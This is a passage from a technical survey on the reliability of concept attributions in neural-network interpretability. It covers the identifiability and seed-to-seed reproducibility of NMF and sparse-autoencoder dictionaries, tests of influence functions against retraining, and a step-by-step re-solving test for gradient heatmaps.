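A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. For NMF, the simplest condition is separability, which means that each atom appears alone in at least one activation. The atoms are then the edges of the region that the activations fill. A method that picks its atoms from the activations can find them, but plain NMF may not. In the running example, even if (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) were both activations, (0.6, 0.8) would still be an acceptable second atom.

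A weaker condition is that the codes are sufficiently scattered. Each code is a point in a space with one axis per atom, and nonnegative codes lie in one corner of this space. The codes are sufficiently scattered if their nonnegative combinations cover the widest circular cone that fits into that corner (there is also a technical condition on where they touch the cone's edge). With two atoms, the cone fills the corner, so the condition amounts to separability. With more atoms, the condition can hold even if no activation is pure.

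If the codes are sufficiently scattered, a method that looks for the dictionary enclosing the smallest volume has a unique solution. For plain NMF, the standard guarantee also requires the rows of the dictionary to be sufficiently scattered, which constrains how the atoms share the network's channels. Both results assume a perfect fit.

Sparse dictionaries can have more atoms than the activation has coordinates, so they need different conditions. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a dictionary is identifiable if every activation uses exactly k atoms, any 2k atoms are linearly independent, and the data include at least k + 1 activations for every combination of k atoms, with no accidental dependencies among those activations. Activations that share the same k atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and the atoms lie where these subspaces intersect.

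Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a related theorem to TopK SAEs. If k atoms are active at a time, the theorem requires k times the square of the number of possible combinations of k atoms. Their smallest experiment has 16 atoms with 3 active at a time, which gives 560 combinations and a requirement of 940,800 activations. In practice, 50,000 random activations were enough for the SAE's atoms to reach an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones. The theorem is therefore stricter than necessary, but a realistic SAE cannot come close to meeting its requirement, since 16,384 atoms with 32 active give about 10⁹⁹ combinations.

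No published work appears to show that a network's activations meet any of these conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) comes closest, with a condition that covers only combinations of atoms that occur. If S is the set of atoms active in either of two inputs, the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S must all lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for some small δ, and this must hold for every pair of inputs. Two different codes with those active sets then can't give the same reconstruction, because their difference would use only atoms in S, which are too distinct to cancel out.

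Nelson and colleagues also require data varied enough that any two atoms sometimes appear apart and each atom is sometimes the only one that two inputs share. They report that the dictionaries SAEs learn in practice approximately satisfy the eigenvalue condition, which makes the codes nearly identifiable. But the guarantee also depends on low reconstruction error, and Li's SAEs, for example, leave 11% to 16% of the variance unexplained.

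In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues call the decomposition "generally not unique" and write that "the absence of formal guarantee for uniqueness must be kept in mind". They suggest sparsity constraints and regularization as possible improvements.

### How much dictionaries vary between runs

To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually pair their atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. An atom counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of atoms were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on Llama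 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight.

Song and colleagues report a more optimistic result, with TopK SAEs on the same model reaching an average cosine of 0.80 between runs. The two results are hard to compare because Song and colleagues used half as many atoms, explained a different part of the network, chose the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, and averaged cosines instead of counting matches. In their data, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Common atoms were more reproducible than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the least.

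The largest experiment is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initialization, and recorded how often each atom of one run reappeared in the others with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Most atoms fell near one of the extremes, as in this comparison of SAE types with 16,384 atoms:

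| SAE type | Active atoms | Variance explained | Atoms found in at least 95% of runs | Atoms found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible. They are more reproducible even than a TopK SAE that explains about the same share of the variance, but they need almost three times as many active atoms to explain it. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible. Song and colleagues found the opposite after tuning each type for consistency, so reproducibility doesn't depend on the type of SAE alone. More training helps only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, the share of atoms that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

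In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared four runs and found an average cosine of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a large vision model. Two relatives of NMF, Convex-NMF and Semi-NMF, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Their stability is encouraging for CRAFT, but only indirectly, because the comparison left out plain NMF, which can't handle negative activations.

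None of these studies compares heatmaps, and the scores probably make heatmaps look more reproducible than they are. A cosine of 0.7 allows two matched atoms to be 46 degrees apart. Even when an atom matches perfectly, the gradient of its coefficient can change. In the running example, the first atom stays fixed when the second moves to (0.6, 0.8), but the gradient of the first atom's coefficient turns by 16 degrees. A direct check is to refit the dictionary with several seeds, match the atoms, and compare the gradients of matched coefficients on the same inputs.

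The order of the data is worth changing as well as the initialization. Most of the experiments above kept the order fixed, so they may understate the variation.

### Making runs agree

One way to get more consistent dictionaries is to restrict which ones are allowed. In an archetypal SAE, every atom must be a weighted average of actual activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the running example this rules out (0.6, 0.8), because no average of activations between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) points in that direction. To reproduce the activations at both edges, the atoms must point along those edges, so the mixing disappears. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as the classical methods, and that a version whose atoms may differ slightly from such averages also matches ordinary SAEs in reconstruction.

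*Beyond SAEs* takes another approach, using its solver to compute better codes during training. The method holds each code fixed while it updates the dictionary and penalizes active atoms that are too similar. On two vision and two language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent, and its coefficients 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six kinds of SAE.

The same paper tested whether a better solver can compensate for a poor dictionary after training. On synthetic data with 3,072 true atoms, a ReLU SAE had learned the dictionary almost perfectly, and replacing its encoder with a solver raised the correlation between the estimated and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE had learned the dictionary badly, and the solver raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. A pipeline can therefore solve its inner problem exactly and still produce coefficients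 that correlate only weakly with the true ones.

Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But during training, some atoms drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests these directions help with reconstruction.

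A dictionary can be the same across runs and still be wrong. For example, a method that returned the same atoms for every network would be perfectly reproducible. The archetypal constraint is a good idea only if the network's concepts lie close to averages of its activations. On synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* found that consistency and accuracy were correlated, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients, but it is unclear which of its synthetic settings most resembles a real network.

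### Rebuilding one run's graph from another's

Li also tested how much of an attribution graph survives a change of seed, using the TopK SAEs trained for that study. Six runs had different seeds, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, Li wrote every atom of one run as a nonnegative combination of a few atoms from the other, and did the same for the encoder vectors. Li then used these combinations to convert one run's graph into the other's.

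The converted graph is exact if the combinations are exact, even if no atom has an individual counterpart. The score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the graph's squared size. A perfect conversion scores 1, and a graph of zeros scores 0.

On the whole graph, the combinations scored 0.57, while matching the atoms one to one scored 0.22. Only 20% of atoms were fit well enough by a single atom from the other run. Much of the apparent disagreement between runs is therefore the same content divided differently among the atoms.

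The combinations scored higher, at 0.85, on the part of the graph that belongs to the first run's active atoms, but this used all of the second run's atoms, including inactive ones. When Li kept only the atoms that were active in the second run, as attribution graphs normally do, the score fell to 0.47. An atom active in one run often corresponds to a combination that includes inactive atoms in the other. Most of these were only just inactive. Restoring the 10% of them nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

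The score also dropped for two further runs that started from the same initialization but saw the data in a different order. The drop was 0.34, compared with 0.38 between seeds.

For a solved code, the conversion between two dictionaries is exact when their active atoms are independent and span the same space. In the running example, the old second atom equals 0.35 times (1, 0) plus 0.75 times the new one, (0.6, 0.8). The new first coefficient is therefore u₁ + 0.35u₂, and its gradient is

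(1, −1.333) + 0.35 × (0, 1.667) = (1, −0.75).

If the two sets of active atoms span different spaces, no such formula exists. Li's lower score suggests this is common for TopK SAEs. A solved code may do better because it has no fixed cutoff that drops atoms with sizeable coefficients, but Li didn't test one.

### Are different dictionaries equally valid?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network truly uses. On this view, two runs can give different dictionaries without either being wrong.

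There is good evidence that this is part of the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the atoms that rarely reappear are concentrated in a smaller subspace, and that this subspace is much the same in every run. They also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 atoms in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of atoms can describe the same plane.

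Spare capacity has a similar effect. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms for data made from 80, its best matches had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true atoms, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. (The first figure ignores the 80 leftover atoms and the second includes them, which probably explains some of the gap.)

The irreproducible atoms also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as reproducible atoms, because they are active less often, and this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the reproducible ones. Automatic descriptions of the irreproducible atoms also mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often. These results are reassuring on average, but they don't reassure someone who is studying a particular irreproducible atom.

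But some of the variation is error. In *Beyond SAEs*, runs agreed more when training used better codes, which would have no obvious explanation if every dictionary were an equally good description. Paulo and Belrose found that many atoms that appear in only one run have clear, accurate descriptions, so each run misses things that another run finds. However, a readable description doesn't show that an atom is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some atoms still got high description scores, but few of them reappeared in other runs.

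Even if two runs produce different heatmaps, a modest claim such as "with this dictionary, the first coefficient depends on these pixels" can be true of both. But "the network recognizes wheels from these pixels" is a claim about the network, so it shouldn't depend on the seed used to learn the dictionary.

When individual atoms don't reappear but the subspace they span does, explaining the subspace is safer. One can project the activation onto the subspace and differentiate the length of the projection, which is the same whichever atoms span the subspace. The resulting heatmap shows where that group of concepts comes from, but it cannot separate the individual concepts.

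## What tests of influence functions show

The parameters of a trained network also solve an optimization problem, and influence functions explain a prediction by differentiating that solution. They estimate how the prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Multiple minima, unfinished optimization and a nearly singular matrix also cause problems for influence functions. But anyone with enough computing power can compare an influence estimate with the result of removing the example and training again.

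### The formula and its assumptions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning. Let θ be the network's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on an example z, and R(θ) the average loss over the n training examples. If one training example z is given a small extra weight ε, training minimizes R(θ) + εℓ(z, θ).

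1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0. This assumes that training has reached a minimum.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. This step assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that there is one minimum to follow as ε changes.
3. Solving gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), which assumes that H is invertible.
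4. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example then changes by about

(1/n) ∇ℓ(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The last step assumes that a straight line is accurate all the way from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n.

This is the implicit function theorem again, with H in place of D_SᵀD_S. For example, if we fit a single number θ to 100 data points whose average is 3, using the loss ½(θ − x)², the best θ is 3 and H is 1. If one of the data points is 13, the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by (3 − 13)/100 = −0.1. The true change is −0.101.

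Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Their loss has many minima, training tends to stop before reaching one, and H often has zero or negative eigenvalues. The standard fix is damping, which replaces H with H + δI. Many methods also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs.

### Early comparisons with retraining

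Koh and Liang first tested a convex problem, logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test image, they removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps and needed a damping of 0.01. For each removed image, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps without it. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

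Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. This loss is zero for every example that the model classifies with enough confidence, and it has a kink where it reaches zero. The influence formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example, because the second derivative doesn't show how close the example is to the kink. When they smoothed the kink slightly, for the influence calculation only, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining. Sparse codes have a closely related problem, since the gradient of a coefficient doesn't show how close its atom is to leaving the active set.

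Later tests on larger networks were less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a tiny network on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on squared parameters that improves conditioning, but fell to 0.51 without it, when the Hessian was singular. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

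They then tested standard image classifiers, using the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | MNIST digits, weight decay | MNIST digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10 photos, weight decay | CIFAR-10 photos, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
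| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Influence estimates generally get worse from the smallest network to the largest, and weight decay does not reliably improve them. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for VGG13 and ResNet18 were better without it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations between estimated and measured influence were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the measured influence was unreliable as well. When they trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size would probably hide the effect of removing a single image.

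### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, their test was easier in one respect, because they calculated influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer, which is a convex problem once the earlier layers are fixed. With larger networks and datasets, they saw the same sharp decline as Basu and colleagues.

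They also object to rank correlation as a measure. The estimates closely follow the true changes, apart from their scale, in one of their examples and deviate a great deal in another, yet both examples have a rank correlation of about 0.85. They further object to the shortcut of continuing training from the trained parameters instead of starting over. During this extra training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum.

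These are good reasons to distrust the published correlations, whether they favor influence functions or count against them. They don't show that the estimates are accurate, and Epifano and colleagues don't claim they do. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still judges that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

### Five parts of the error

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between the influence-function estimate and the result of retraining into five parts and measures each one.

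The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. Suppose two parameters start at (0, 0), one training example requires θ₁ = 1, and another requires θ₂ = 1. Training ends at (1, 1). If we remove the second example and continue training, the parameters stay at (1, 1) because they still fit the remaining example. If we retrain from scratch without it, training ends at (1, 0). The influence estimate is zero, which correctly predicts the result of continuing but not of retraining from scratch.

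Damping, which adds δI to the Hessian, causes the proximity gap. It has the same effect as penalizing the parameters for moving away from their trained values. In the example with 100 numbers, setting δ = 1 halves the estimated effect from −0.1 to −0.05.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Suppose it stopped at θ = 2.9 instead of 3. If we remove the data point 13 and continue training, θ ends at 2.899. A retraining test that compares this with 2.9 misleadingly suggests that the removal did almost nothing. Continuing with all the data would have raised θ to 3, so the removal lowered the result by 0.101. The influence formula, evaluated at 2.9, correctly gives −0.101.

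The other two parts are approximation errors. Linearization error comes from replacing a curve with a straight line, and solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and measured how far each part moved the network's outputs on the training data. The scale of the outputs differs between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

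| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

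A better linear solver would barely improve these estimates as predictions of retraining, since most of the discrepancy has other causes.

### The question the estimate does answer

Bae and colleagues then looked for a question to which the damped formula is a good answer. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θₛ stands for the parameters at the point where training stopped, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

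(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how much the network's output on training example i has changed. It is the height of the loss at the new output above the tangent at the old one. With squared error or cross-entropy, this amounts to training on the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, so the current parameters are optimal by construction, even if training never converged. The second term makes the network worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF therefore describes how the network changes if it gets worse on z while everything else changes as little as possible.

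Influence function estimates agree well with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For five networks trained on MNIST, the correlation between estimated and true changes in test loss was between 0.81 and 0.99 for the PBRF, between −0.55 and 0.45 for retraining from scratch, and between −0.28 and 0.51 for continued training.

Bae and colleagues also corrected the retraining test for unfinished training. They continued training once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. On four datasets, correlations with the influence estimate rose from a range of 0.05 to 0.44 to a range of 0.52 to 0.92. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from comparing the estimate with a quantity that included the effect of longer training.

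*If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* concludes that influence functions are not necessarily fragile but give accurate answers to a different question from leave-one-out retraining. This is fair, but the paper derives that question from the influence function formula, so the agreement mainly shows that the linear approximation and the solver work, not that anyone wanted this answer. Raising the damping strength δ shrinks the solver and linearization errors but widens the proximity gap, so the estimate more accurately describes a network that is less free to move away from its trained weights.

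Whether the PBRF can stand in for retraining depends on the use. Finding mislabeled data only requires a ranking of the examples. When Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images, inspecting the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. But if a publisher asks whether a model would have given some answer without a particular book, the PBRF isn't enough, because the question is about a model trained without the book from the start.

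Later papers have adopted the new target, the PBRF, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as exact for the PBRF rather than approximate for retraining. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) gives another limited interpretation, in which the estimates predict the effect of a few more training steps and lose accuracy after that.

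### Differentiating the whole training run

Another approach keeps the original question but computes a different derivative. Training is a finite sequence of steps, so one can backpropagate through all of them to the weight of each training example. This is unrolled differentiation on a very large scale. It doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian, because it differentiates the training steps actually taken.

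Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the training run exactly. Two runs on the same data can produce different networks because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random, and no method can attribute that difference to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the initial parameters and the data order, and ask what the same run would have produced if the data had been different.

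Tests of MAGIC compared its predicted losses with the true losses after retraining without random sets of training examples. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since the older methods are designed to predict the average behaviour of new runs. MAGIC is less accurate when 20% of the data is removed, because its predictions are still linear.

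One main drawback of the method is that each test example needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training once. For one test example, that is less than the older methods need, but for thousands it is far more. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the derivatives for many test examples together.

The training procedure also has to be smooth: a small change in the data weights must cause only a small change in the derivative. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so even their exact derivative predicts little. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modifies the procedure to make it smooth. A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the derivative leaves out the influence of any data used in those steps.

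Averaging over runs addresses the different question of how a training recipe responds to its data, regardless of which network a run produces. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) averages influence scores over networks trained with different seeds. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the single trained network with a distribution over nearby parameters, which avoids inverting the Hessian. This method matches the best classical influence functions, which is a modest result if the standard is retraining.

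### Results on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

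Another kind of test, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, not whether it predicts the effect of removing examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combine such a test with retraining. They remove every sentence with some property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, from the training data and train a second model on the rest. They then keep only the test sentences that the model trained on all the data gets right and the second model gets wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. They count how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential have the property.

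They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three approximations of the Hessian. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right one ("The boy hurt himself"). The best results for the largest models varied widely:

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
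| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, a standard word-matching search, found the reflexive sentences perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse on the rest. The crudest approximation, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, was consistently the weakest, so including the curvature helps.

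A highly ranked sentence can be relevant even if it lacks the property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the other highly ranked sentences for the grammatical patterns were similarly related. The results for facts are harder to defend. With one of the better approximations on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to their scaling of the scores. They used only one training seed, so the percentages could change with another.

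### What carries over to fitted codes

A code with a frozen dictionary avoids most of the five gaps. The fit is convex, so if the best code is unique, every starting point leads to it. The solver can run to convergence, and the matrix is small enough to invert exactly, usually without damping.

The remaining source of error is linearization, which matters more for codes than it did for the networks. Removing one example out of thousands barely changes the training objective, so a linear approximation works well. Covering part of an image can change the active set several times, which a linear approximation doesn't capture. The low correlations for deep networks come mostly from problems that a small convex fit doesn't have, so they don't indicate how often heatmaps fail.

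The lesson about damping does carry over. The damped gradients of the near-duplicate atoms were stable, but like the PBRF they measured a different quantity from the intended one, because they were not derivatives of the code that the pipeline reports.

Recomputing a code takes far less work than retraining a network, but it is a fair test only if it uses the same dictionary and the same rule for choosing among solutions. The comparison should also include the size of the change, because a rank correlation can be high even when the errors are large.

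When the dictionary is also fitted, the problem is much more like training a network, because it too has many minima. Anyone who differentiates through that fit, for instance to find which training images shaped a concept, is computing an influence function and faces all five gaps.

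## Testing a finished attribution and choosing a repair

Someone who receives a heatmap seldom gets the solver's logs, but can test most of the heatmap with the dictionary and the activation. The basic test is to change the activation slightly, solve for the code again, and check whether the coefficient changed by the amount its gradient predicts.

### The re-solving test

1. Compute the gradient g of one coefficient with respect to the activation. Record σ_min of the active atoms, which limits how much the code can magnify a change, and the smallest margin, expressed as the distance the activation can move before the active set changes.
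2. Choose several directions r of length 1 and several step sizes h. The steps should run from about a tenth of the smallest margin up to the distance that a real edit of the input moves the activation.
3. For each combination, solve for the code at a + hr with the original settings. Divide the change in the coefficient by h and compare the result with g · r.
4. Repeat with a different starting code or update order, with a tolerance ten times tighter, and with the penalty (if there is one) halved and doubled.
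5. Refit the dictionary with several seeds, match the atoms and repeat the comparison for the matched coefficient.

An NNLS or Lasso code with independent active atoms is exactly linear until its active set changes, so a numerical check of its derivative can use fairly large steps. Most other functions curve and need very small ones. Here, very small steps amplify solver error. If the solver leaves an error of up to 0.0001 in the coefficient, the comparison at h = 0.001 can be off by 0.2. A mismatch that appears only at the smallest steps therefore points to the solver's tolerance rather than an error in the gradient.

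The choice of test directions also matters. In the running example, with atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and activation (1.8, 0.6), the exact gradient of u₁ is (1, −1.333), but the encoder described earlier gives (1, 0). Both gradients predict a change of 1 per unit along the encoder's own direction, (1, 0), so testing only that direction would miss the error. Testing random combinations of the atoms would reveal it. A few unrestricted directions are also worth including, to check that the gradient has no component outside the span of the atoms.

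### How each fault looks

The table gives the change in u₁, divided by h, when a₂ increases by h and a₁ stays fixed. The activation is (1.8, 0.6) except in the third row.

| Setup | Predicted | Re-solved, h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| Gradient damped with δ = 0.1, code undamped | −0.842 | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| Exact gradient at (0.9, 0.6) | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1 | −0.333 |
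| Third atom (0, 1) added, solver updates atom 2 first | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| Third atom (0, 1) added, solver updates atom 3 first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit puts the second atom at (0.6, 0.8) | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The damped gradient is wrong at every step size, because it isn't the derivative of the reported code. At (0.9, 0.6), the gradient is right until a₂ has risen by 0.075. The first atom drops out at that point, and the gradient's error grows as a₂ rises further.

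When the code isn't unique, each solver's gradient perfectly matches the changes in that solver's own output, so the fault shows up only when results from the two starting points are compared. Similarly, every test that holds the dictionary fixed misses the error caused by refitting it.

Poor conditioning does not cause a mismatch between predicted and actual changes. Two near-duplicate atoms produce very large gradients that correctly predict very large changes, so the procedure has to record σ_min separately. The table's first and third rows both have a σ_min of 0.447, but the smallest margin falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

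Changing the penalty λ is another way to find a nearby boundary. On a fixed active set, the Lasso's gradient doesn't depend on λ, so any change in the gradient means the set has changed. At (1.8, 0.6), raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change the gradient of u₁. At (0.9, 0.6), the same increase removes the first atom from the active set, and the gradient becomes (0, 0).

A small margin is a reason to solve again, but it doesn't prove that the gradient fails. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses margins in a planning method built on sparsemax, a function that turns scores into weights, many of them exactly zero. The margins give a radius within which the set of nonzero weights is guaranteed to stay the same. Of 1,120 random changes larger than that radius, only 321 altered a set, and a direct check of the inequalities caught all 321.

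### From a correct derivative to a true explanation

Agreement at small steps shows that the number is the derivative of the reported coefficient, but not that the derivative predicts the effect of covering part of the image. Testing this prediction requires covering the part, running the network to get the new activation, and solving for the new code.

This second test can also separate the network's errors from those of the inner problem, if it compares three numbers:

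- the change that the full gradient, from pixels to coefficient, predicts;
- the change that g predicts from the activation's actual movement;
- the change in the re-solved coefficient.

The gap between the first two comes from the network, because its activation didn't change linearly. The gap between the last two comes from the inner problem. Suppose the activation starts at (0.9, 0.6), backpropagation predicts that covering a patch lowers a₁ by 0.05, and covering it really lowers a₁ by 0.3. The three numbers for u₁ are then −0.05, −0.3 and −0.1. The heatmap's prediction is off by only 0.05 because an error of 0.25 from the network is mostly canceled by an opposite error of 0.2 from the inner problem. On another image the two errors might add up instead.

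Even a heatmap that correctly predicts the effect of every edit may reveal little about the network, because it explains a coefficient that the network never computes. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate that no atom reaches, with the value 0.1. The code for (1.8, 0.6, 0.1) is still (1, 1), and the reconstruction misses only 0.3% of the activation's squared length. But if the network's output is 3a₁ + a₂ + 50a₃, the output is 11 with the real activation and 6 with the reconstruction, and all the tests of the gradient would still pass.

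In *FACE*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues make this argument about NMF in general. To a first approximation, the error in the output is the reconstruction error multiplied by the derivative of the rest of the network, and NMF does not limit that derivative. They therefore add to the objective the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities before and after reconstruction. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.02 means that no class probability has moved by more than 0.1. Ordinary NMF gives no such guarantee, but running the rest of the network on Du shows how much the output has changed. If it has changed little, removing the concept and running the rest of the network again tests whether the prediction depends on that concept.

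### Fragility that comes from the network

Ordinary gradient heatmaps are fragile even when no code is involved. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly moved every pixel in 512 ImageNet photographs up or down by 8 units. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 for each of three attribution methods. Changes designed to mislead did more damage, and in a picture of a trailer truck they shifted the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

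The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity differs between them, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are broken. A small change δ to the input alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A linear model's second derivatives are zero, so its heatmap never changes.

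The same formula shows what an inner problem adds. While the active set stays the same, a coefficient is a linear function of the activation, so

∂²uᵢ/∂x² = g₁ ∂²a₁/∂x² + g₂ ∂²a₂/∂x² + …

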